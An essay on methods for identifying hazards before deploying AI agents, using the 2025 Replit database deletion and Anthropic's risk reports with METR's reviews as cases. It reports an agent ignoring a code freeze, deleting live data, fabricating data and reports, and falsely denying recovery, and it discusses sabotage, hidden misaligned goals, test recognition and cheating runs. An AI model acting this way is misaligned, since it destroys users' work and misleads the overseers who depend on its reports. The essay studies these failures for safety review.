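# Structured hazard identification for pre-deployment review of AI agents

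## What a pre-deployment review looks for, and two ways of looking

A pre-deployment review examines an AI agent before a company releases it or uses it in its own business, to help decide whether to go ahead. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell (a text window for giving a computer commands), a web browser or the company's accounts with outside services. Unlike a chatbot, whose wrong answers a person still has to act on, an agent may act on a misunderstanding itself. Hazard identification is the part of the review in which people work out how the agent could cause serious harm. Reviewers seldom design a test or a safeguard for a danger that nobody has written down, so much of the rest of the review depends on this part.

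An agent is built around a model, the trained program that chooses each next step. A review needs to cover more than the model, because whether a bad choice does any damage depends largely on things outside it. Suppose an agent that handles a firm's bills mistakes a draft invoice for an approved one. If the agent is only allowed to prepare payments, a clerk finds an odd entry the next morning. If it is also allowed to send them, the same mistake results in a payment, and the damage depends on the account's limit and how quickly the bank can recall the transfer.

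*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a coding agent working inside an AI company. The system it examines includes the developers who prompt and oversee the agent, the checks that its code must pass, the monitoring and the company's policies. As the paper notes, other safety-critical industries learned long ago that a hazard can arise from the way such parts interact even when no single part has failed. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook of July 2025 for companies that provide AI models, is similarly broad. Its safety chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, applies only to model providers, but it lists access to tools, the level of human oversight, poor infrastructure security and interactions with other AI systems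 as possible sources of risk, alongside the model's own capabilities and tendencies.

### Loss, hazard and enabling condition

Safety engineers distinguish between several things that people ordinarily call "danger". For example, a driver parks on a steep street without pulling the handbrake. An hour later, the car rolls downhill and breaks a pedestrian's leg.

The broken leg is the loss, an outcome that those responsible for a system, or those affected by it, regard as unacceptable. The hazard is the car's earlier state, standing on a slope and free to roll. A hazard is a state of the system that, together with unfavourable surroundings, leads to a loss. The surroundings matter because on an empty street the same car might have come to rest harmlessly against a kerb. Enabling conditions are facts about the system, its setting or its organisation without which the incident would not have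 happened, or would have been less likely. Here they might include the driver's habit of trusting the gearbox to hold the car, the lack of a warning chime, and a hire company that hands over the keys without explaining the brake. An inspection of the car alone would miss some of these.

No part of the car in this story has to be broken. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) contrasts two definitions of a hazard. Traditional safety methods define it as a potential source of harm, typically one that arises when a component fails, whereas the STPA handbook defines it as a state of the whole system. An inspector using the traditional definition might well pass the car because every part of the brake works, while one using the handbook's definition would object that the car is standing on a hill with the brake off.

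Carlucci and colleagues name six losses for their coding agent and concentrate on two: the loss of proprietary information and the loss of human control over the company's own infrastructure or code. One hazard that could lead to both is a mismatch between the safeguards and the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. The company could create this mismatch just by upgrading the model without changing the safeguards.

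A catastrophic failure mode is a way of failing that would cause mass casualties, very large damage or a lasting loss of human control. The example would become one if the car were a loaded petrol tanker and there were a school at the foot of the hill. The driver's omission and the physics would be the same. This is a reason to take small incidents seriously as evidence about large ones, though it doesn't prove that large ones will happen the same way.

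California's lawmakers put numbers on a related idea in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which readers can find in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI legislation. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of a few kinds of conduct:

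- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evasion of the control of its developer or user.

The statute measures harm by injuries and dollars, so it would not cover a model that permanently escaped human control but hurt nobody and destroyed nothing. The term "catastrophic failure mode" includes this case as well as those the statute covers.

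### Starting from the incident, or from the experts

There are broadly two ways to fill the list of hazards. One is backward analysis, which includes any structured method that starts from an assumed incident or loss and traces what could have produced it. In a premortem, the simplest such method, the leader tells a team that its plan has failed, and each member writes down why. A fault tree is a diagram that shows the combinations of events that would cause the assumed incident, with an AND where several events must occur together and an OR where any one is enough. For example, a parked car rolls if the handbrake is off AND the gearbox is in neutral. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst starts from losses and then asks how each control action in the system, such as an order to shut the agent down, could become unsafe, and why.

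STPA reasons mostly backwards. It begins with losses and ends by tracing causes, but in between the analyst examines every control action in turn, whether or not anyone suspects a problem with it. Carlucci and colleagues call the method "forward-looking", but they seem to mean that analysts use it before an accident rather than after one. A team can do that and still reason backwards, starting from an accident that has not happened.

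The other way is the expert-opinion audit, in which qualified people study the system without a fixed search procedure, then use their judgment to list the hazards and reach a verdict. In the case of the car, an experienced mechanic and a road engineer would look over the vehicle and the street and tell the owner what worries them. They may notice something nobody would have thought to assume, perhaps that water from a leaking pipe freezes across that street every January. But a reader of their verdict often cannot tell whether they considered some other danger and dismissed it, or never thought of it.

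Backward analysis has a similar problem, because someone has to choose which incident to assume. A team that never imagines the car rolling into the river won't trace the causes of that incident, however carefully it draws the fault tree for the car hitting a pedestrian.

Some structured methods work forwards. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each part of a system could fail, then works out the effects. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which is common in chemical plants, a team takes each step of a process and considers deviations from what the designers intended, such as too much flow, no flow or flow in the wrong direction. Carlucci and colleagues set aside both methods for their agent. They argue that FMEA suits single components better than the interactions between them, and that HAZOP depends on well-defined steps with a clear design intent.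 They also set aside fault trees because, they say, these are built from failures of individual parts and need a clearly identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. The objection about triggering events is weaker for abrupt incidents. An unauthorised payment, for example, happens at a particular time, and an analyst can easily put it at the top of a fault tree.

In practice, reviewers mix the approaches. An analyst who uses STPA needs an initial list of hazards, and Mylius suggests taking it from threat modelling, which involves working out who or what could do harm and by what route, and relies heavily on expert judgement. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that identifying losses, drawing the system's boundary and deciding what counts as a controller all require interpretation, and that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly arrive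 at different hazards. In their view, structured methods offer a record of those judgements that somebody else can audit. Experts, meanwhile, often reason backwards from accidents they remember. The approaches therefore differ in degree, according to how much of the search a written procedure determines and how much depends on the particular people doing the review.

### What companies describe and what the rules require

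The hazard identification methods that AI companies describe publicly tend to rely on expert judgement. Mylius examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which set out how the companies will decide whether a model is safe enough to develop further or release. Drawing on earlier surveys of the frameworks, he reports that where the companies described how they identify hazards, they mentioned workshops and exercises with experts, internal discussions and expert forecasting. He found no systematic method. He read editions from 2024 and 2025, and the companies may do more internally than they publish.

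Mylius concludes that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly confident that a company has missed no significant risk. That seems right, but a systematic method is not enough by itself if two competent teams can apply the same one and identify different hazards.

Neither the EU code nor SB 53 requires a particular method. According to the European Commission, providers that sign the code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. Signatories commit to a structured process of risk identification, at least before they place a model on the market. Under the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they must compile possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, taking into account serious incidents and near misses, and then analyse the nature and sources of those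 risks. They must always include four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they develop scenarios and model how the harm might come about. This resembles backward analysis, though the code requires only "state-of-the-art" modelling and also lists expert interviews and panels among the ways to gather information. SB 53 is less specific about method. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Under the text in AGORA's archive, developers of the largest models with annual revenues above $500 million must publish how they define and assess the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how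 they use third parties, and how they review these assessments before they deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. It appears that a developer could comply with either an expert workshop or a fault tree.

### Four yardsticks, and the trouble with hindsight

If the rules leave the choice of approach open, it has to be justified by how well each approach works. Four criteria are useful for judging this, though doing better on one can mean doing worse on another.

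The most direct measure of a review is the share of later incidents that the reviewers had listed beforehand. Used alone, it favors long lists. If one team lists 200 hazards and another lists 20, and the first team's list includes nine of the ten incidents that follow while the second's includes six, the first team scores better. But a company that had to act on all 200 entries might have run out of time or patience before it reached the nine that mattered. Counting false alarms corrects for this. A false alarm is an entry that later study or testing shows could not have led to a loss; an entry doesn't count as one just because no loss has happened yet. Few reviewers go back to check, so this number is usually the hardest to get.

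Agreement between teams can be measured without any incidents. Two teams review the same system separately and then compare their lists of hazards. If the lists differ widely and the extra entries are sound, each team missed something, and a company that had hired only one of them would not have known. Close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since two teams with the same training may miss the same hazards. The last yardstick is the burden of the review, chiefly the hours of skilled work and the delay to a release.

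The first yardstick cannot be used for catastrophic failures. Carlucci and colleagues put the historical rate of catastrophic loss of control at zero, so there are no such incidents to score a review against. Any judgement about these failures has to rest on smaller incidents, other industries and the remaining yardsticks.

Even where incidents exist, hindsight bias distorts the score, because people see an event as more predictable once they know its outcome. Suppose a review contained the line "agent may misuse credentials", and months later the agent finds a forgotten password in a file and uses it to send a payment. Someone who knows this will readily count the line as a hit, even though it might have covered many different incidents and would not have led anyone to search for the file. The bias can also work against the reviewers. After the incident, leaving the password there looks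 like plain negligence, and people easily forget that the reviewers faced thousands of files with nothing to mark that one out.

Backward analysis is especially prone to hindsight bias when the incident really happened. An analyst who knows the outcome will tend to trace the branches that lead to it and leave the others less developed, so the finished diagram looks like one any careful team would have drawn in advance. A fairer test uses a list that the reviewers finalized in writing before the incident, or asks analysts to analyze an old accident without telling them what happened.

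## Tracing an incident backwards: a coding agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025, a coding agent deleted the live database of an app that its user was still building. The agent belonged to Replit, a company whose service lets people make software by describing what they want in ordinary language, known as vibe coding. The user was Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. Outsiders can follow the incident fairly closely because Lemkin posted about the project almost daily and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, answered him in public. The incident was small, and Lemkin got his data back.

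### What happened

Lemkin, who is not a programmer, started the app around 10 July. By 13 July, the agent had already overwritten the app's database once "without asking", according to the timeline in *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025), which was compiled from Lemkin's posts. In a 17 July post that appears in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports.

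He had by then ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change the program. Heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports from his screenshots that a file of standing instructions for the agent also barred it from making changes without his explicit permission. SaaStr's own account reports eleven warnings in capital letters during the freeze.

On 18 July, Lemkin announced that the database was gone. It contained 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The data was real, but heise online describes the app as a demo and puts the damage at about 100 hours of lost work.

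When Lemkin demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked" when the database "appeared empty". Developers use this kind of command to make a database's tables and columns match those defined in the program's code. The agent added that it had assumed the command would be safe, according to Analytics India Magazine.

These replies are weak evidence because a language model composed them after the event, in response to angry questions, and they are not a log of what the software did. They also don't explain why the database would have looked empty before the agent ran the command. Either something had emptied it earlier or the agent's query had gone wrong. NDTV reported that Masad promised a postmortem, but Replit does not appear to have published one. The firmest statement is in his post of 20 July, where he confirmed that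 the agent, while working in development, had deleted data from the production database (the one behind the live app that customers use).

The agent could do this because Replit used a single database for preview, testing and production. Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that sharing one database made changes simpler. But Lemkin's team wrote afterwards that they had never imagined that production shared a database with the others.

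The agent then replied that nobody could restore the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reproduces Lemkin's 19 July post reporting that the rollback had worked after all. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback covers database changes, but Masad acknowledged that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documents. On 20 July, Lemkin posted that nobody could enforce a code freeze in an app like Replit. He wrote that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after that post.

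According to Fortune (2025), Masad's remedies were to separate the development and production databases automatically, improve rollback, and provide a planning mode in which a user can discuss ideas without the agent changing the code.

### Building a fault tree

Suppose a reviewer at Replit had analysed the agent before the company first offered it. She writes "the agent deletes live data" at the top of a page and asks what must have been true for that to occur. The assumed incident is the top event. Under it she puts the conditions that could produce it, then the conditions that could produce those, until she reaches facts that she does not want to break down further. A simple version might look like this:

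- **The agent deletes live data** (AND: all three of the following)
  - The agent runs a destructive command (OR: either of the following)
    - A. It misjudges the state of the database and tries to repair it.
    - B. It runs a test that wipes the database first.
  - The command can reach live data (OR: either of the following)
    - C. Development and production share one database.
    - D. The databases are separate, but the agent holds a password to the live one.
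  - E. Nothing outside the agent holds the command back until a person approves it.

The reviewer can prevent the incident by blocking any one branch under an AND, but has to block every branch under an OR.

A cut set is any collection of the lettered facts that is enough to cause the top event. A, B, C and E form a cut set, but B is unnecessary because the other three are enough. A cut set is minimal if removing any one fact leaves a set that is no longer enough to cause the top event. This tree has four minimal cut sets: A-C-E, A-D-E, B-C-E and B-D-E. Separating the databases eliminates the two that contain C and leaves the two that contain D. An approval step that the agent cannot skip eliminates all four, because they all contain E.

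The code freeze is missing from the tree. It was text that the agent read, so it could make A less likely but could not stop the command once the agent had issued it. Adding "the freeze fails" as a fourth branch under the AND would wrongly treat it as another barrier between the command and the data. In SaaStr's *The Complete Guide to Vibe Coding*, Lemkin estimates that instructions such as "NO CHANGES WITHOUT ASKING" cut unwanted changes by roughly 80%. That is one user's impression, but it suggests that the freeze worked as a request that the agent usually followed.

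### When one choice removes two protections

If the reviewer can estimate how often each fact holds, she can also estimate the probability of the top event. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the agent runs a destructive command in 0.02 of its tasks, or one in 50. One project in ten has no separation between its databases, and one in ten has no approval step. If the three facts are independent, meaning that knowing one tells her nothing about the others, she multiplies:

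0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002

That is one deletion in 5,000 tasks. Now suppose the same one project in ten lacks both protections, because its owner picked a "quick start" option that turns them both off. The reviewer should count that choice only once:

0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002

This is one deletion in 500 tasks, ten times the earlier rate, although each protection is missing as often as before. Engineers call the quick-start option a common cause. It also shortens the minimal cut set from three items to two: a destructive command and one choice on a settings page. A reviewer can notice that change without any numbers.

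Of 1,000 hypothetical projects, 100 would have no separation. In the independent case, only 10 of those would also lack an approval step, while with the common cause all 100 would. Over 100 tasks, a project with neither protection has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, of at least one destructive command. About 9 of the 1,000 projects would therefore lose live data in the first case and about 87 in the second. The average in the second case is only one deletion in 500 tasks because all the risk falls on the users whose projects have neither protection.

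Lemkin was in that group. Replit normally used a shared database, and according to SaaStr's account, users could only work with the agent where destructive actions were possible. For a project like his, both factors of 0.1 become close to 1, so the chance of a deletion is about the same as the chance of a destructive command. Even if his 80% figure for capital letters also applied to destructive commands, the invented rate would fall only from 0.02 to 0.004, and the chance of losing the data over 100 tasks would still be about one in three.

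Nobody outside Replit knows the real rate, and some safety engineers doubt that such a rate means much. In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that multiplying probabilities makes sense only for failures that occur at random in a stable pattern, such as corroded tanks bursting. They say software and people don't behave that way. The objection is somewhat weaker for AI agents, because their output varies from run to run and a tester can count how often a given situation ends badly. But the count holds only for that situation. An agent that never runs a destructive command on a healthy database may run one half the time on a database that looks empty, and a tester who hasn't thought of that case will measure a failure rate of zero.

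### The theory behind STPA

Like Carlucci and colleagues, Leveson and Thomas also object that fault trees are built from failures. Engineers who picture an accident as a chain of failures try to make each part more reliable or put barriers between one failure and the next. This works well when the parts behave the same way together as they do alone.

Accidents often happen without any component failing. The handbook describes a car rental company on the coast of Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. People there travel between islands by ferry, and when the ferries moved, every parked rental car disabled itself. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. No component had failed, and the anti-theft device had worked as its designers intended.

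STPA is based on an alternative called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses its actions using a process model, which is its understanding of the state of the process. Accidents can happen when this model is wrong. As the Mars Polar Lander came down in 1999, its legs unfolded and the movement produced false signals in the landing sensors. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The engineers knew the sensors produced such signals, but nobody had written this into the software's requirements.

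The Replit deletion followed the same pattern, if the agent's explanation is right. A query returned nothing, so the agent treated the database as empty and ran a command that would have been harmless if it were, but the database contained data and the command destroyed it.

### Four steps on the same system

STPA's first step is to name the losses and hazards. For Replit's agent, an analyst might choose two losses: the permanent loss of a user's live data and the loss of the user's work. One hazard might be "work in development can alter live data", a state nobody needs. "The agent can write to a database" would be a poor choice, because the agent needs that ability for its job. Leveson and Thomas make the same point about an aircraft in flight, a state that can end in a loss but that no airline wants to prevent. A second hazard might be "the user has a false belief about the data's condition".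 Each hazard can be reworded as a constraint, such as "work in development must not alter live data". The handbook also recommends constraints for when a hazard occurs anyway. If something does alter live data, someone has to find out and be able to restore it.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up. Replit is at the top, since it decides what the platform allows. Below it, the user instructs the agent, which changes the code and the database. The user can also publish the app or roll it back directly through the platform. The user gets feedback from the agent's messages and the app.

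Leveson and Thomas warn that an arrow in this diagram shows only that someone can send a command, not that anyone will obey it. The diagram reveals two weaknesses: the freeze passes through the agent it is supposed to restrain, and no arrow runs from the user to a lock on the database. Much of the user's information about the damage also comes from the agent that caused it.

In the third step, the analyst asks how each command could lead to a hazard if it is missing, given when it shouldn't be, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stopped too soon or kept going too long. The table applies these four questions to two commands.

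| How the command becomes unsafe | The agent changes the database's structure | The user orders a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The agent rewrites the app but not the tables it depends on, and the live app loses new entries | The user orders no freeze before leaving the agent to run overnight |
| Given when it should not be | The agent makes the change while development and production share a database | The user freezes everything while damaged live data needs a repair |
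| Wrong time or order | The agent makes the change before anyone has a backup | The order arrives after the agent has started a destructive command |
| Wrong duration | The change stops halfway, with some tables converted and others not | The freeze lapses because the user stops repeating it |

An analyst will quickly discard a few of these entries, but the last one in the freeze column, where the freeze wears off, is more interesting. Lemkin warns in his guide that if users leave out the instruction for even a few prompts, the agent will go back to making unauthorised changes. Someone asking only "could the freeze fail?" might not think of this, because a freeze sounds like a setting that stays on until the user changes it.

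The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe command could come about. The analyst writes loss scenarios of two kinds. In one, a controller gives an unsafe command, often because its process model is wrong. In the other, a controller gives a safe command and nothing carries it out. The Replit system yields at least three scenarios:

1. The agent gets an empty result from a query, treats the database as empty and runs a command that deletes what is really there.
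2. The user believes that a freeze locks the app. He leaves live data within the agent's reach and makes no separate copy. The order is a sensible one, but nothing enforces it.
3. After a deletion, the agent reports that recovery is impossible. The user believes this and never tries the rollback.

The second scenario does not quite fit Lemkin. By 17 July, according to Rebholz, he was already worried about whether his freezes would hold. He was misled more about the database. He seems to have thought that he would lose some code if a freeze failed, when he could also lose the live data. A different user might well have trusted the freeze and also made this mistake about the database.

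Each scenario points to a different repair. For the first, the platform could make the agent confirm through an independent check that a table is empty before it changes the structure. For the second, a freeze should revoke the agent's write access, so that the freeze holds however the agent interprets the instruction. For the third, the platform should show the available backups on a screen that the agent doesn't control.

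A fault tree could have included all of this. A thoughtful analyst might write "the user believes that the freeze is a lock" in a box under an AND gate, but fault tree analysis doesn't require her to consider beliefs. STPA does, because she has to ask what every controller, including the human ones, thinks is going on. It also takes more effort. Two commands produced eight entries here, and Carlucci and colleagues applied the same four steps to a far larger system, an agent working inside an AI company.

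### Checking the repairs

The finished analysis also helps in examining what the company did afterwards. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database, although for most apps it can read a copy. This restriction removes C from the tree for ordinary apps, regardless of what the agent has understood.

By design, the agent can still affect the live database through one route. When a user publishes a new version, the agent's changes to the structure of the development database are also applied to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a trial on a temporary copy and waits for the user's approval. The protection has therefore moved to E, and it depends on whether the user understands what they are approving. For example, if the agent renames a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, the platform drops the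 old column's data. A professional developer would probably see the danger, but Replit sells to people who aren't developers.

The freeze got less attention. Lemkin's company welcomed the planning mode but noted that it would not truly enforce a freeze. Lemkin kept using Replit, and in a later article for SaaStr he told other founders that separating development from production "isn't optional anymore".

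### Where the analyst's judgement enters

In both methods, much of the result depends on choices left to the analyst, such as the top event. If the top event is "live data deleted", Lemkin's case is a full-scale incident. If it is "live data permanently lost", the case is a near miss, and the tree needs another branch for the failure of recovery, where the agent's false statement about the rollback would belong. Neither top event covers the database of 4,000 fictional people that, The Register reports, the agent created. Creating it deleted nothing, but the fake records could have harmed a business just as badly by misleading it.

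The analyst also chooses where to draw the system boundary. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing it around whatever the designers have some control over, so Replit and its customers should draw it differently. Lemkin could have kept his real data elsewhere, but he could not redesign the platform, so for him the shared database was part of the environment. When a user asked about overwriting live data in the forum thread *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, the reply was that Replit did not directly allow separate databases. Replit controlled both the database design and the choice of model. heise online reports that the agent was running on Claude 4 Sonnet at the time rather than the larger Opus 4, apparently for cost and speed. An analyst who draws the boundary around the software alone will not ask who chose the model or whether they tested the alternative.

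The analyst must also decide where to stop. She could end a branch at "the agent misjudges the state of the database", or she could ask why the query came back empty, and then why nobody had tested the agent on an empty result. A sensible rule is to continue until she reaches something the company can change. An explanation such as "the agent panicked" fails this test because it doesn't identify anything an engineer could fix.

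Hindsight influenced all these choices. Four of the five lettered facts in the tree come from reports of the incident and its aftermath, the exception being D, the stray password. A reviewer working before July 2025 might still have found C, because programmers ordinarily keep development away from live data, and users in the forum thread were already asking about this while the shared arrangement was still in place. She is less likely to have predicted that an agent would delete the data and then wrongly deny that a backup existed.

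The tree is also missing a branch that the news reports of July 2025 would not have revealed, and such gaps are easy to overlook in a finished diagram. According to Replit's current documentation, under its older system a copy of an app, known as a fork, kept the original's database address, so both apps and their published versions used the same database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss. In the meantime, careful users had a reason to make forks, which Lemkin's own guide recommends as a safe place to experiment.

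## Reviewing by expert opinion: Anthropic's risk reports and METR's outside reviews

A reviewer who draws a fault tree for an agent like Replit's has a procedure to follow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies much more on judgement. Since 2025 its staff have written risk reports, in which they gather what the company knows about a model, consider how the model might contribute to a catastrophe and rate the risk in words such as "very low". Anthropic has also asked METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, to read drafts of some reports, question the company and publish an opinion.

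The reports do have some structure. Those on sabotage and misalignment list risk pathways, which are intermediate outcomes, such as a model quietly weakening the company's safety research, that could lead to a catastrophe. They then examine how each outcome might come about and what might prevent it, which is a form of backward analysis. But Anthropic chose the pathways using its own judgement. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview, it writes that it believes its six pathways are "sufficiently representative" of the risks it means to cover.

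### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 28 October 2025. It looked at sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself, against its developers' intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It rated the risk as very low but not fully negligible. The models it covered, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, were already in public use, so this was not strictly a pre-deployment review.

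Two other Anthropic employees reviewed the report internally. METR's team received a draft on 20 August and gave its opinion on the version of 26 October. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team saw the full text, including passages that Anthropic kept out of the public version, as well as the draft internal review and samples of test data. The team could question staff but could not directly verify some of the answers, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown.

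METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. Several concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Anthropic used this reasoning as evidence of what the model was trying to do, but that evidence is less reliable if training has put pressure on what the model writes in it. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that its reply might be wrong, and revised parts of the report.

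This is probably the outside review's clearest achievement, and it required both a fixed question and a reviewer who didn't settle for the first answer. METR wanted to check the company's other answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. By the time it published, it had interviewed one, who didn't contradict the company on anything substantial.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but disputed parts of the argument. It thought Anthropic was too confident that Opus 4 could not hide misaligned aims, and that the company had understated how misleading its tests might be if the model recognised them as tests. It also couldn't tell how Anthropic had decided that some kinds of sabotage were too complex for the model. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones.

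### Claude Opus 4.6

The next review was faster. Anthropic shared its draft report on Claude Opus 4.6 with METR on 11 February 2026, received a draft review two weeks later, and had revised the report by 3 March. METR again saw the passages Anthropic withheld from the public, five of them this time, and asked the company more than two dozen questions.

The new report listed eight pathways instead of nine, dropping one about leaks that harm the developer. It kept a pathway about sabotage at other developers, but METR noticed that it no longer listed one of the pilot's assumptions among those its conclusion depended on. That assumption was that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's. METR asked Anthropic to restore it, and the objection still stood after the revision.

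METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists two major disagreements. First, Anthropic's tests for misaligned aims may not have been sensitive enough. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR had also counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for the previous model, although it had not checked both models in the same way. Second, Anthropic offered very little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. METR marked its agreement as "Uncertain" for one of the four main claims in Anthropic's report, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

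Anthropic's revision led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. But METR's updated review still has "Uncertain" in the same place and reaches the same overall verdict, that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer working before a release doesn't have that evidence.

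### A survey of 16 people

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 covered more kinds of danger, and METR reviewed one section of it between 6 March and 8 May. In that section, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. The model had scored so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests no longer set a useful limit, so Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's opinions.

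Anthropic asked 16 participants whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Three thought this likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic went back to those five and decided that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected and expected Anthropic to correct the text.

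METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists other problems with the survey. The lowest probability option was "<50%", so people who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer. One heading also suggested the expected answer by referring to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also thought the question was too narrow, because a model that carried out all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up AI research dangerously.

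METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found Anthropic's original evidence inadequate, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It relied on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any risky scientific field.

In three reviews, METR found significant faults in Anthropic's reasoning but still accepted its verdict. This needn't mean that the reviewers were lenient, because the verdicts seem to have depended less on the details of Anthropic's arguments than on two broad facts: the models were not yet capable enough to be very dangerous, and nothing terrible had happened. The first becomes less true as models become more capable, and the second is not available as evidence before a model is released.

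### Claude Mythos Preview and the August correction

Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview followed on 7 April 2026 and rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Because Anthropic had released the model only to certain customers, the report left out pathways that ran through outside use. It also left out "honest mistakes", although the February report on Opus 4.6 had included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as one way that a model could do great harm. If Replit's agent really did misread the database, a similar accident on a catastrophic scale might therefore have counted under the February report but not under the April one.

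In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think these errors made the model dangerous, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected a passage about testing the monitoring system, because the test had covered only one key component. Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team had access to the redacted passages, and the company said some outside reviewers would also get access.

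The latest report, published on 14 August 2026, raised the rating for misalignment to "low" because of a series of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating to reflect its uncertainty, after senior people had argued on both sides.

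Anthropic also disclosed that, for eleven months, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access without these filters. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it acknowledged that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It changed that report's rating from "very low" to "low" for help with already known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is.

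This is a serious miss for an expert audit, because the authors were experts on their own company and still left out an entire group of users. METR had little chance of catching it, since it had not reviewed the sections on chemical and biological weapons and acknowledges that it lacks expertise in that field. If the authors had been required to diagram every route by which people reach the models, someone might have asked about contractors, but only if that person knew how the platforms worked. Anthropic concluded that other, similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely. Its August report contains several more disclosures. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists among them a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

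Anthropic also had a Claude model review part of the August report. The model had access to internal documents, messages and code, and took 24 minutes. It wrote that the section was largely faithful, but that one passage was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and that Anthropic could have published some account of an incident it had redacted in full. Anthropic agreed that the criticisms were fair but published the report without fully addressing them. Such a quick review is useful, but as the model also noted, a Claude model can hardly give an independent opinion on Claude models.

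### What judgement adds

A template would not necessarily have been a better choice for Anthropic, because several of the most useful observations in these reviews would be hard to get from one. For example, no standard form includes a question about whether a company has counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

Experts can also weigh evidence that both lowers and raises concern. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its experiments had methodological faults and had probably overstated how well Opus 4.6 could act covertly. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults. A procedure that only replaced the old score with a lower one would have missed the added doubt about the other experiments.

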